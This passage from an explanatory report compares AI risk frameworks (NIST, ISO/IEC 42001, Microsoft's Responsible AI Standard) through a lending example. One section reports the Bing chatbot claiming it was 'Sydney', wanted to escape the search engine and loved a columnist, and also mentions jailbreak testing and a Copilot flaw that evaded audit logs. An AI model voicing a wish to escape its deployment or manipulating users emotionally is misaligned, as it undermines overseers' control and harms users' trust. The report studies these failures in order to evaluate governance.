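Suppose the lender makes 2,000 loans a month and expects 5% of borrowers to miss a payment within six months. That is 100 borrowers, with a standard deviation of about 10 if they miss payments independently of one another (√(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 9.7). An alert at 130 would almost never go off by chance. But if a downturn raised the true rate to 6%, the expected number would be only 120, and the alert would go off for about one in five monthly batches of loans. The lender again has to choose, because an alert at 120 would go off for about half the batches at the 6% rate but would also give a false alarm every three or four years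 at the 5% rate.

Either alert would come at least six months after the lender made the loans. The lender should therefore also watch for changes in the applications, such as a sudden fall in incomes. Neither kind of monitoring covers refused applicants. NIST mentions "feedback loop risks" under Measure 2.4, but the suggested actions there don't include approving a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off.

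### The revision

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. According to NIST, the plan instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. The administration argued that AI should reflect facts and allow free speech, and should not promote a social agenda.

How much this changes for engineers depends on how broadly NIST reads the instruction. The existing material includes several passages that it could affect.

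- On climate, NIST suggests under Measure 2.12 that organisations track energy use, water use and greenhouse gas emissions. A narrow edit could keep the energy and water measurements and drop the reason for collecting them.
- On diversity, the Playbook's suggestions include evaluating whether a team is demographically diverse. Removing this would change who does the testing more than what they test.
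- On equity, NIST's discussion of fairness under Measure 2.11 refers to "equality and equity". Deleting two words would make little difference to the lender, but deleting the comparisons between groups would remove the most detailed guidance it has on finding discrimination.
- On misinformation, the generative-AI profile has a risk called "information integrity", which concerns false and misleading content. The lender's letters would still come under confabulation, which is a separate risk.

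If the model is much less accurate for women, it is a worse model, whatever one thinks of diversity policy, so validity alone justifies some comparison of groups. An engineer could therefore do part of this work under Measure 2.5. But a model could be equally accurate for every group and still base its scores on past discrimination, which a search for technical errors could miss. Because the framework is voluntary, removing the guidance wouldn't change the lender's legal duties, but it would leave the lender with less help in meeting them.

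NIST kept building on version 1.0 during the revision. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), published on 7 April, announced a profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The planned profile uses the existing trustworthiness characteristics and emphasises resistance to attack, predictable behaviour and safe failure. For example, operators would harden a plant-monitoring system against malicious input and watch for conditions outside the range they have verified. The lender needs similar safeguards in a recession.

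The profile may eventually matter to lenders directly, because the US government counts financial services as critical infrastructure. But none of the note's eight example systems is about lending or discrimination. Sheh and Stanley invited organisations to submit use cases and point out gaps in current guidance, so banks could raise lending and discrimination there.

The framework's name changed next. Executive Order 14434, published in the Federal Register on 2 October 2026, introduced the term "super intelligence" (SI). OCC explains that the term covers everything US law previously called artificial intelligence, and the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. SI therefore includes systems that don't exceed human ability, such as the lender's fairly ordinary credit model.

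On 9 December 2026, NIST announced the draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 and asked for public comment. The announcement's graphic shows the same four functions as before: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. An organisation that has arranged its work around them should be able to continue doing so. Their survival is unsurprising, because they name activities and have nothing to do with the subjects the White House wanted to remove. The first places to compare the draft with version 1.0 are the seventh characteristic, fairness, and the material corresponding to Measures 2.11 and 2.12.

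NIST plans to update the Playbook only after it has revised the framework, so for a time organisations may have a new framework but detailed suggestions written for the old one. The lender has little reason to wait, because most of the work described above, such as checking that refusal letters give the real reasons, would be worth doing under either version.

### Use and effect

There is some evidence that organisations use the framework. NIST maintains a collection of examples from organisations that apply it or build on it, and Deng and colleagues' review of 161 practitioner studies reports firms adapting it to their own needs. These examples show that some organisations found the framework worth the effort, but not how common its use is, because organisations with a success to describe are more likely to offer an example.

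The framework came with no evidence that it improves deployed systems, because NIST left that measurement for later. Even a long list of users isn't evidence of improvement.

The effect of adopting the NIST framework would be unusually hard to measure in banking. The Playbook repeatedly cites the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, and NIST notes that model inventories are already common in managing that risk. A bank that never adopted the framework might therefore have many of the same practices, and a study comparing it with an adopter could find almost no difference even if the practices work well. Lenders outside bank supervision would make a better test, because adoption would change more of what they do.

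Organisations that adopt the framework set their own limits, which also makes its effects harder to measure. If one lender allows a maximum gap of three points and another allows eight, an average of their results describes neither well. Researchers would have to record each organisation's limits as well as whether it adopted the framework.

They would also need a common measure of how well systems perform, and NIST has begun work that could help. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, July 2026) describes the agency's AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Exclusive test data are valuable because developers can't train a model on answers they have never seen. If the platform covers a similar task, its grades could help the lender choose a language model for its letters. But the grades would describe the model as supplied, so the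 lender would still have to check whether its own letters gave applicants the right reasons.

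## ISO/IEC 42001 and certified management systems

NIST's framework has no outside inspection, so a lender that says it follows the framework may be the only one that knows how well it does so. Outsiders can inspect an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023 (ISO, 2023). The standard sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation runs some part of its work.

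ISO had already published management standards for quality (ISO 9001), the environment (ISO 14001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure, so a company that has one of these systems can extend it to AI. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) reports that the British company TVS SCS UK did this by comparing the AI requirements with its existing systems and adapting its information-security processes to cover much of the work.

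### The plan-do-check-act cycle

The main requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10, which follow a cycle known as plan-do-check-act.

- Plan (roughly Clauses 4 to 7): the organisation decides which activities the management system covers, writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, sets objectives and provides trained staff. It also designs processes for assessing risks and impacts.
- Do (Clause 8): staff carry out the assessments and deal with the risks they find.
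- Check (Clause 9): the organisation measures its results and audits itself, and senior managers review the findings.
- Act (Clause 10): the organisation corrects failures and removes their causes.

The lender might set an objective that at most 1% of its refusal letters give a wrong reason. Software compares each letter with the applicant's score, and a loan officer checks a sample every month. One month, 4% of the sampled letters are wrong. The engineers discover that the supplier has replaced the language model, so they fix the instructions and add a test that runs after every replacement. The new test is the most valuable part because it should prevent the same failure from recurring.

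The planning stage includes an impact assessment, a written analysis of how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. Davies writes in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* that the assessment has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The lender would therefore have to consider how a wrongful refusal could harm the applicant, though it still decides how much weight to give that harm.

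### The controls the lender has to choose

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls, a count confirmed by RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List*. They fall into nine areas.

| Area | Controls | What the lender might do |
|---|---|---|
| AI policies | 3 | Write a policy on automated lending and review it every year |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Name the person responsible for the credit model, and give staff a way to report concerns |
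| Resources | 5 | Record the data, tools, computers and skills that each system depends on |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Analyse the effects of refusals on applicants and on society |
| System life cycle | 9 | Specify, test, document and monitor the credit model, and log its decisions |
| Data | 5 | Record where the loan data came from, check their quality and document how engineers prepared them |
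| Information for interested parties | 4 | Tell loan officers about the model's limits, and plan how to report incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Stop the sales team from using credit scores for other purposes |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Agree with the language model's supplier who handles which failures |

The lender doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls, and it can add its own. It produces a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and the reason for each inclusion or exclusion. For example, the lender might exclude the control on customers because it doesn't sell AI systems. An auditor should question this, because loan applicants are customers too, and NIST links that control to its own guidance on collecting feedback from outsiders.

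The link comes from a table in which NIST matched its subcategories with a late draft of the ISO standard. It pairs the subcategory on fairness and bias with only two controls, both about impact assessment: one for individuals and groups, and one for society. None of the 38 controls is specifically about testing for fairness. A careful lender would compare error rates for men and women as part of its impact assessment, but another might write only a few paragraphs about the importance of equal treatment.

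Data quality is similarly flexible. ISO defines it as data meeting "the organization's data requirements for a specific context". If the lender requires only complete and correctly formatted records, its data could pass even though they omit every applicant the previous model refused. Annex B gives more detailed guidance and, according to Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* (2025), encourages organisations to document known biases. If the lender documented this one, its engineers would at least know that they need better data.

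### What a certificate asserts

A lender can use the standard privately or hire a certification body to audit its management system. Certificates typically last three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets AI-specific rules for certification bodies. These rules add to the general ones for auditing management systems and cover conflicts of interest, auditors' competence and the length of an audit. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) says competence rules are needed because the market is new.

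A certificate means that an outside body examined the lender's management system, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard's requirements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) emphasises that certification doesn't establish that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum accuracy for a credit model and no maximum gap between groups. The organisation sets its own objectives, and ISO defines effectiveness as how far the organisation carries out its plans and achieves its planned results, so a lender with undemanding plans could be highly effective.

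The lender could keep its certificate while 4% of its letters were wrong, provided it had noticed the problem and was correcting it properly. This is reasonable for a management standard, since firms that find their own errors shouldn't have a reason to hide them. But an applicant who received a misleading letter might take the certificate to mean more than it does.

The organisation also chooses which of its activities fall within the scope of the management system, so the lender could leave out the credit model and certify only the way it runs the letter-writing system. Someone who saw "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on the lender's website would need to read the scope to find this out.

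An audit is also a poor way to find faulty outputs. Suppose an auditor inspects the lender's procedures and also compares 20 letters with the scores behind them. If 4% of all letters are wrong, there is a 44% chance that all 20 are correct (0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44). The auditor would do better to establish whether the lender itself checks enough letters. Even then, those checks may show that a control isn't working, and ISO warns in its definition that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

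*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that certification doesn't establish compliance with the EU's AI Act either. ISO/IEC 42001 has become a European standard, which the Slovenian standards body, SIST (2026), published in May. But it isn't one of the Act's harmonised standards, so a certified lender has done only some of the work needed to comply.

### Companion documents

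Several other ISO/IEC documents have the technical or procedural detail that the main standard leaves out.

- ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) is guidance on impact assessments, including when to do them and how to record them.
- ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) is guidance on managing AI risks.
- ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) describes sources of bias in AI systems and ways of measuring it, including fairness metrics.
- ISO/IEC 24029 is a series on the robustness of neural networks. Its second part (2023) covers formal methods, which can prove, for instance, that small changes to an input will never change a decision.
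- The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning.

If the lender's credit model is a neural network, its engineers would probably learn more about testing from the documents on bias and robustness than from ISO/IEC 42001 itself, but the lender can get its certificate without using those documents.

### The fair-housing criticism

In 2026, the Responsible AI Lab of the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights organisation, reviewed ISO/IEC 42001 and impact assessments from Canada and Ontario, with housing and lending in mind. Its paper, *A Framework for Evaluating AI Risks and Benefits*, identifies four recurring gaps in existing assessments: a lack of quantitative fairness tests, no meaningful input from affected people, a focus on the period before release, and too little attention to benefits.

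The impact-assessment guidance, ISO/IEC 42005, partly addresses these complaints. Its contents include sections on directly affected people, on benefits as well as harms, and on monitoring and review (ISO, 2025). ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to keep measuring their results, so the complaint about timing is less convincing than the others.

The lack of fairness tests is more serious. The best defence of this omission is that general processes and detailed tests belong in different documents. In *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) recommend a mix of the two, because detailed rules go out of date as technology changes, while a duty to find and reduce risks does not. A fairness test designed for credit scores would be little use for a language model that writes letters, and the standard has to cover both.

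This explains why ISO left the tests out of the main standard, but it doesn't solve the problem for loan applicants. Allison-Hope and colleagues also think detailed requirements often belong in voluntary industry standards rather than laws, because standards are easier to update. If so, standards bodies could write a fairness test for lending and let certifiers check that lenders use it. Without something like this, the Lab is right on its most important point.

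The Lab's own alternative has 60 questions that users can score and includes a step on fairness metrics. That makes it more specific for a lender. But scored questions don't guarantee consistent answers, as the Norwegian trial of the EU's assessment list showed.

### Evidence from ISO/IEC 42001 and its predecessors

There is little direct evidence on the effects of the AI standard. *CORTEX* (2025) cites two studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, that report gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations adopted it. These gains mostly benefit the adopter. A company's reputation could improve after certification whether or not its credit model did.

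Older management standards have had more time to produce results. The most useful evidence concerns OHSAS 18001, a workplace-safety standard that became the basis for ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it requires organisations to have certain processes but does not set the results they must achieve.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined safety certification records from 1995 to 2016 with government data on injuries at individual American workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, a clear selection bias. To separate this from the effect of certification, the study matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and used difference-in-differences. It estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led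 to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

These effects are large for a standard that sets no limit on injuries, but they could be overstated. A factory that hired an excellent safety manager might apply for a certificate in the same year, and researchers would then attribute the manager's results to the certificate.

BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* reports that the study included roughly 300 certified workplaces and presents the result as conclusive. BSI sells certification, and a larger Danish study makes its confidence hard to justify.

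*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 adopters of certified safety systems with 12,297 matched workplaces between 2010 and 2018. The adopters' rate of severe accidents was already 14% lower two years before certification and was 15% lower three years after it, so the gap had barely changed. The researchers also found no reduction when they counted all reportable accidents.

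A further 20% fall after certification would have lowered the adopters' rate of severe accidents to about 69% of the other workplaces' rate (0.86 × 0.8 ≈ 0.69). The measured figure was 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from 75% to 97%. The starting figure is also uncertain, so the Danish results don't completely rule out an effect that large, but they provide no evidence of one.

Dyreborg and colleagues could not tell whether the early gap arose because safer workplaces were more likely to apply or because workplaces improved while preparing for their first audit. If preparation made them safer, certification would have helped, but that improvement would not show up in a study that started counting on the date of the certificate.

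Selection can also make certified companies look worse. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,898 certified Spanish companies with 3,249 uncertified ones. The certified companies had fewer minor accidents, at 54 per 1,000 employees against 62, but far more deaths, at 0.59 per 1,000 against 0.05. Only the difference in deaths was statistically significant. Certificates were more common in dangerous industries, so this difference doesn't show that certification causes deaths. The study was a single survey, so it also can't show whether any company became safer.

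The evidence on other standards is thinner. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues describe a study by Levine and Toffel of nearly 1,000 matched Californian companies, in which injury rates fell slightly among those that adopted ISO 9001. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because the routines of a quality standard seem to have helped reduce injuries, which it wasn't designed to do. They also cite a study of 3,152 car-industry suppliers in North America, in which companies that had to report toxic releases were more likely to get ISO 14001 certification. That finding doesn't show whether companies pollute less once certified.

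### Certifying without changing practice

Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues also review research on "symbolic adoption", in which a company gets a certificate to satisfy customers or regulators and carries on much as before. They report that companies adopt ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 mainly to gain legitimacy. A company with that motive can still improve, so the finding doesn't mean that most of them change nothing.

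A survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces, *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts*, suggests that purely symbolic adoption is uncommon, at least for safety. Certified workplaces reported more formal procedures and more practical prevention than uncertified ones. A small group reported many procedures but little prevention, which could mean the procedures were for show. Since the workplaces described their own efforts, the survey may underestimate how common this is.

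Symbolic adoption at the lender could look respectable. A compliance officer writes a thorough impact assessment and a director signs it, but the engineers never read it. The auditor finds a complete document with the right date. A better check would be to ask the engineers what they changed because of the last assessment, and then look for the change in the code.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

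The safety studies show that a process standard can work, but not that it works reliably. How well this carries over to AI depends partly on whether an organisation finds out about the harm it causes, because the checking stage of the cycle relies on that information.

| Standard | Who is harmed | How the organisation finds out |
|---|---|---|
| OHSAS 18001 | Its own workers | Injuries happen on site, and employers usually have to record them |
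| ISO 9001 | Its customers | Customers return faulty products or complain |
| ISO 14001 | Neighbours and the environment | It measures emissions, sometimes because the law requires it |
| ISO/IEC 42001, at the lender | Refused applicants | It mostly doesn't, unless it goes looking |

The 20% estimate from American workplaces is a poor forecast of how much certification would reduce wrongful loan refusals. An injured worker is absent the next day and the employer often bears some of the cost, whereas a wrongly refused applicant goes elsewhere and the lender's records show an ordinary refusal.

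It may be a better guide for problems that the lender already sees. Missed payments appear in the lender's accounts, much as faulty products come back to a factory. A certified lender might therefore become better at avoiding bad loans without becoming better at recognising good applicants. It could even become worse at recognising them if its staff raised the approval cut-off after every missed payment.

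ISO 14001 would be the closest comparison, because pollution also harms people outside the company, but the research described above provides little evidence of the standard's effect. Pollution is also easier to measure, since a company can put a sensor on a chimney. The lender's nearest equivalents to a sensor are sampling its letters, counting how often loan officers reverse a disputed refusal, and approving a few applicants below the cut-off at random. ISO/IEC 42001 allows all of these, and an auditor could check them if the lender included them in its plans.

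Another difference is that a supplier could replace the lender's language model several times between annual audits, while a factory's machines may stay the same. An auditor can review how the lender handled those replacements, but only after applicants have received their letters.

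## Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves each organisation to write its own detailed rules for building AI. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is a set of such rules, binding on the company's product teams. Microsoft began using version 1 internally in the autumn of 2019 and published version 2 in June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022). According to Microsoft's reference guide, a core group of more than 30 researchers, lawyers, designers and engineers wrote version 2.

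Version 2 divides six principles into 17 goals.

| Principle | Goals |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Impact assessment; oversight of serious harms; fitness for purpose; data governance; human oversight and control |
| Transparency | Systems that decision-makers can understand; information about capabilities and limits; disclosure that people are dealing with AI |
| Fairness | Similar quality of service for different groups; small differences in who gets resources and opportunities; few stereotyping or demeaning outputs |
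| Reliability and safety | Known operating conditions; plans for failures; monitoring and feedback |
| Privacy and security | Compliance with the company's privacy standard; compliance with its security policy |
| Inclusiveness | Compliance with the company's accessibility standards |

The privacy, security and inclusiveness goals only refer teams to other company rules. Each of the other 14 goals has a stated aim, a description of the systems it covers and a numbered list of requirements. Seven of them also recommend tools or practices, such as the fairness toolkit Fairlearn.

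The product team does most of the work the standard requires, including keeping evidence, but it needs approval from named reviewers and must take some problems to a central Office of Responsible AI. Tags on the requirements show whether a finding belongs in the internal impact assessment or in a Transparency Note for customers, and whether the team must repeat a test after release.

### The loan model under the standard

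Suppose a Microsoft team builds the lender's credit model. One fairness goal covers systems that directly affect who gets resources in finance and six other fields, including housing and employment. For this model, requirement F2.4 means the team must document "the target maximum difference (absolute or relative)" between groups' loan approval rates.

This is more definite than the EU's assessment list, which leaves the choice of fairness definition open. The model in the earlier example made no errors but approved 80% of men and 60% of women, so the team would record a gap of 20 percentage points. If the team's target was five points, it would have to reconsider the data and design, with a lawyer's advice. It could then keep some of the gap by documenting "justifiable factors", which would presumably include repayment rates. Microsoft also requires the team to tell customers about any remaining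 gap, but the customer here is the lender, so applicants might never hear of it.

Whether a team passes can also depend on whether its limit is absolute or relative. If the lender approves 8% of men and 5% of women for its cheapest loan, the absolute gap is three percentage points, but women's approval rate is 37.5% lower than men's. The team would pass with an absolute limit of five points but fail with a relative limit of 20%.

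Requirement RS1.4, on reliability, tells the team to set acceptable ranges for the conditions that affect the system, and "an acceptable error rate for the system when operating within these ranges". The team might specify that at most 6% of approved borrowers will default while unemployment is between 3% and 7%. If unemployment reached 9%, the team would have to decide whether the model was still reliable enough, needed more work or was unsuitable for those conditions. It would also need a plan for withdrawing the model, including how long that would take. Engineers can apply this requirement more easily than the EU AI Act's requirement of an "appropriate level" of accuracy.

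Microsoft's standard, like NIST's framework, lets the team choose the numbers, but Microsoft also requires the team to write them down and then test against them. This makes it harder to relax a limit after seeing the results. Missing a target doesn't necessarily stop a release, though. For some goals, a team that misses its "Responsible Release Criteria" consults its reviewers and documents a plan for managing the gap until it can close it.

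The standard is better than the EU's list on explanations. The team has to identify both the people who make decisions and the people subject to them, and test whether both groups can interpret the system's output reasonably well, so a letter that only loan officers understood would fail.

### Impact assessments and sensitive uses

Microsoft (2022) also published its impact assessment template. A team usually completes the assessment while it is still deciding what the product should do, and needs its reviewers' approval before development starts. The team updates the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds a new use, and before each new stage of release.

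For the credit model, the team would record:

- how the model is supposed to solve the lender's problem
- what data it needs, and whether the existing loan records are suitable
- who will oversee the model, use its scores and be subject to its decisions
- which groups of applicants are most at risk of unfair treatment
- how predictable failures, such as wrongful refusals, would affect people

The team also answers questions that identify a "Sensitive Use". Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* lists three triggers: an important effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, a risk of significant physical or psychological injury, and a threat to human rights. A credit model would probably meet the first. The team would then report it to the Office of Responsible AI, which can add requirements. If a sensitive use demands higher quality than usual and the system misses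 its release criteria, the Office decides what happens next.

In its announcement of version 2 of the Standard, Microsoft (2022) says its responsible-AI programme, including a Sensitive Uses review, led it to restrict who could buy Custom Neural Voice, which makes synthetic copies of real voices, and what they could use it for. Microsoft also added technical checks that the speaker was taking part. Its current rules for deploying other companies' AI applications prohibit any use in a separate category, "Restricted Uses".

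### Changes that Microsoft attributes to the standard

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its Azure Face service would stop inferring people's emotions, age, gender and several other attributes from their faces. Microsoft closed these features to new customers immediately and let existing customers use them until 30 June 2023, according to its post on facial recognition. The company kept the capability for accessibility tools such as its Seeing AI app.

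The decision fits the standard well. The standard's fit-for-purpose goal requires teams to document how well a model's output represents the intended concept. Microsoft's reasons included that scientists don't agree on what "emotions" are and that inferences from facial expressions are hard to generalise across regions and groups. But the standard may not have been the main cause. *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’* (Hill, 2022) reports that activists and academics had criticised such software for years.

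Microsoft also began requiring customers to apply for access to facial recognition and show that their intended use was acceptable. An outsider can confirm both policies exist by trying to use the service. It is much harder to find out whether the policies reduced harm, because a refused customer could buy similar software elsewhere. Useful evidence would include how many customers Microsoft turned away and what those customers did next.

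Researchers outside Microsoft did test its third example, speech recognition. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. It used 2,141 audio clips from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length.

They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words the software substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number the person said. If someone says 100 words and the software substitutes 20, drops 10 and inserts 5, the rate is 35%. The five systems averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate of the five, but its rates were still 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers.

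Koenecke and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gap. The systems' vocabularies covered 98% to 99% of the words each group used, and publicly available language models, which predict the next word, did slightly better on the Black speakers' words. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. The problem therefore seemed to lie in how the systems processed sound, and the researchers recommended more diverse training recordings.

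Microsoft concluded that its testing of speech recognition before release had not covered enough of the diversity in people's speech. It hired a sociolinguist and tried to collect more varied data, but its 2022 announcement gives no error rates measured after these changes. *Decoding disparities*, a later study of conversations between nurses and patients, tested two Amazon systems as well as Whisper and Wave2Vec. It didn't test a Microsoft system, so it doesn't show whether Microsoft's error rates fell.

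The order of events also weakens the case for the standard. Outside researchers found the speech problem, Microsoft worked on it, and the lessons then went into version 2, which Microsoft says "records the pattern we followed". This is a good way to write rules, but it doesn't show that the rules improved the product.

A difference-in-differences comparison would be a better test. Researchers would run all five companies' current systems on new recordings, because the companies could have trained on the data Koenecke and colleagues published. They would then check whether Microsoft's gap had fallen further from its 2020 level of 12 percentage points than the other four companies' average gap had fallen from about 17.

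Of the three changes, only the speech work has an outside measurement of performance, and it covers only the period before the change. Researchers measured Microsoft's face-analysis errors before and after an outside audit, but both measurements predate version 2 of the standard.

### The Bing chatbot

Microsoft released a limited preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. The launch announcement linked the product to years of work on making Microsoft's AI systems "responsible by design" (Microsoft, 2023). Within about two weeks, the *New York Times* had put the chatbot on its front page. In a long exchange with the columnist Kevin Roose, the chatbot produced messages claiming that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him (Fortune, 2023).

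Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the product's first week, that chats of 15 or more questions could become repetitive or provoke replies in a tone it hadn't intended. It also reported that 71% of users' ratings of the AI-powered answers were positive, and argued that developing such a product "can't be done solely in the lab". Microsoft then limited the number of exchanges in each chat.

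Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) says the company developed the product in line with its Responsible AI Standard. In late summer 2022, experts began trying to provoke harmful responses from GPT-4, the underlying model. Other testers attacked the chatbot itself before release. Microsoft also developed ways to measure harmful content, statements unsupported by search results, and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

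Microsoft's defence has some merit, because the preview was limited, the company responded quickly, and the standard calls for monitoring and correction after release. Microsoft (2023) later described learning in the open as part of its responsible approach.

However, chat length is the sort of operating condition for which RS1.4 requires a tested range, and Microsoft set the limit only after users had found the problem. Microsoft could probably have found it in the lab. Its account of its testing describes a program that plays the user in simulated conversations with Bing, and such a program can continue for 50 exchanges almost as easily as for five.

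Users may also have given Microsoft some warning. Fortune reports that people in India seem to have encountered similar behaviour months before Roose did. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India since late 2020, and that what it learned had helped with the new Bing.

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review advanced models before release, and Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models reviewed. But Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarising a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed it. If this account is right, Microsoft bypassed its strongest check on releases by releasing the model as a test, even though members of the public were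 using it.

Microsoft says Bing followed the standard, so it can't blame the failure on a team that ignored the rules. Either the standard didn't require enough testing of long conversations, or the team and its reviewers applied it too loosely.

### The ethics and society team

On 6 March 2023, a month after the Bing launch, Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's principles. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the team had about 30 people in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. The closure came during layoffs of 10,000 people across the company.

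A former employee told Platformer that colleagues would read the Office of Responsible AI's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team's job was to show them how to apply the principles. In a recording of a meeting about the reorganisation, a vice president said the chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly.

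Microsoft said it had increased the number of people doing this work, in product teams and the Office of Responsible AI, over the previous six years. The vice president had also described the reorganisation as moving expertise into product teams. That could be an improvement, since ethicists who work with engineers every day may influence more decisions than those in a central team. But they may also find it harder to recommend a delay if they report to a product manager.

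The two sides also disagree about Bing Image Creator. The ethics team had warned that the tool could closely imitate living artists, and suggested blocking their names in prompts. Employees say Microsoft launched it in several countries without blocking the names. Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. Both statements could be true if Microsoft chose a different remedy.

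### The record in 2026

Microsoft published its latest transparency report on 1 September 2026, according to the web page for the *2026 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). It had rewritten the standard over the previous year. A Developer Chapter now covers AI Microsoft builds, with core requirements for models, platforms and applications and additional requirements for particular situations, such as AI agents. A new Deployer Chapter covers applications Microsoft gets from other companies. Microsoft organises its whole responsible AI programme around NIST's four functions and adds a central review before release.

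One addition, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, requires measures against human-like behaviour in chatbots and against users' emotional entanglement with them. The policy would have applied to the Sydney conversations, which took place more than three years before the report.

Most of the report's headline figures measure activity.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
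| More than 450 Sensitive Use reviews, July 2025 to June 2026 | Cases handled | How many led to a change or a refusal |
| Nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, same period | Cases handled | How many serious problems reviewers found or missed |
| 99% of employees completed conduct training that covers responsible AI | Attendance | What they do differently |
| More than 100 operations by the AI Red Team in 2025 | Testing effort | How many attacks succeeded, and whether the repairs worked |
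| More than 600 AI safety or security cases in 2025, from over 11,000 submissions | Reported problems | Whether products became less safe or people reported more |

The Office has handled over 1,900 Sensitive Use submissions since 2019, roughly a quarter of them in the latest year. Nearly 30% of that year's cases involved custom systems for customers, and 10% of those, or about 13 cases, were in financial services. Some of these may have resembled the lender's model.

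The report gives less information about results. Before releasing the image generator MAI-Image-2, for example, staff examined more than 2,000 generated pictures and found "only a very small number" that were potentially harmful. The report doesn't give the number, so readers can't compare this model with the next one. Some of the most specific figures are about productivity, such as a 20% increase in the number of cases that human-resources staff handled with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

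In a more informative case, outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the usual audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records, reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it. This is evidence about a deployed product, although Microsoft investigated itself.

Microsoft breaks down the 450 Sensitive Use cases by technology and type of customer, but not by outcome. The number of refusals would help, but it would be hard to interpret alone, because zero refusals could mean that reviewers approve everything or that teams drop their worst ideas before submitting them. Microsoft could report how many cases its reviewers approved unchanged, approved with conditions, and refused, and how often systems in each approved group caused incidents after release.

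## Model cards and datasheets

Much of the work that Microsoft's standard requires of product teams is documentation. Datasheets for datasets and model cards for trained models are templates for this kind of documentation, and any developer can use them without adopting a company's full set of rules.

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet listing its characteristics and test results. Their template has seven groups of questions:

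- Motivation: who created the dataset, why, and who paid for it.
- Composition: what the data contain, whether they are a sample, and which groups of people appear in them.
- Collection process: how and when the creators got the data, and whether the people in them consented.
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what the creators changed, and whether they kept the raw data.
- Uses: which tasks the data suit, and which they don't.
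- Distribution: who can have the data, and on what terms.
- Maintenance: who corrects errors, and what happens to old versions.

In the composition questions, Gebru and colleagues ask whether the dataset is a sample from a larger set and, if so, whether it is representative. They worded their questions to discourage the bare "yes" that the EU's assessment list allows, so the lender would have to write that its loan records leave out everyone the previous model refused.

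"Datasheets for Datasets" reports a trial of its questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers moved them into the sections on each stage of the work. The paper also recommends reading all the questions before collecting any data, while the plan is still easy to change.

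### The lender's model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a companion document of one or two pages with nine sections. The lender might fill it in like this:

| Section | What it covers | The lender's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version and type | Version 3, April 2026; decision trees; contact the credit-risk team |
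| Intended use | Purposes, users and uses to avoid | Personal loans up to $20,000; not for setting interest rates |
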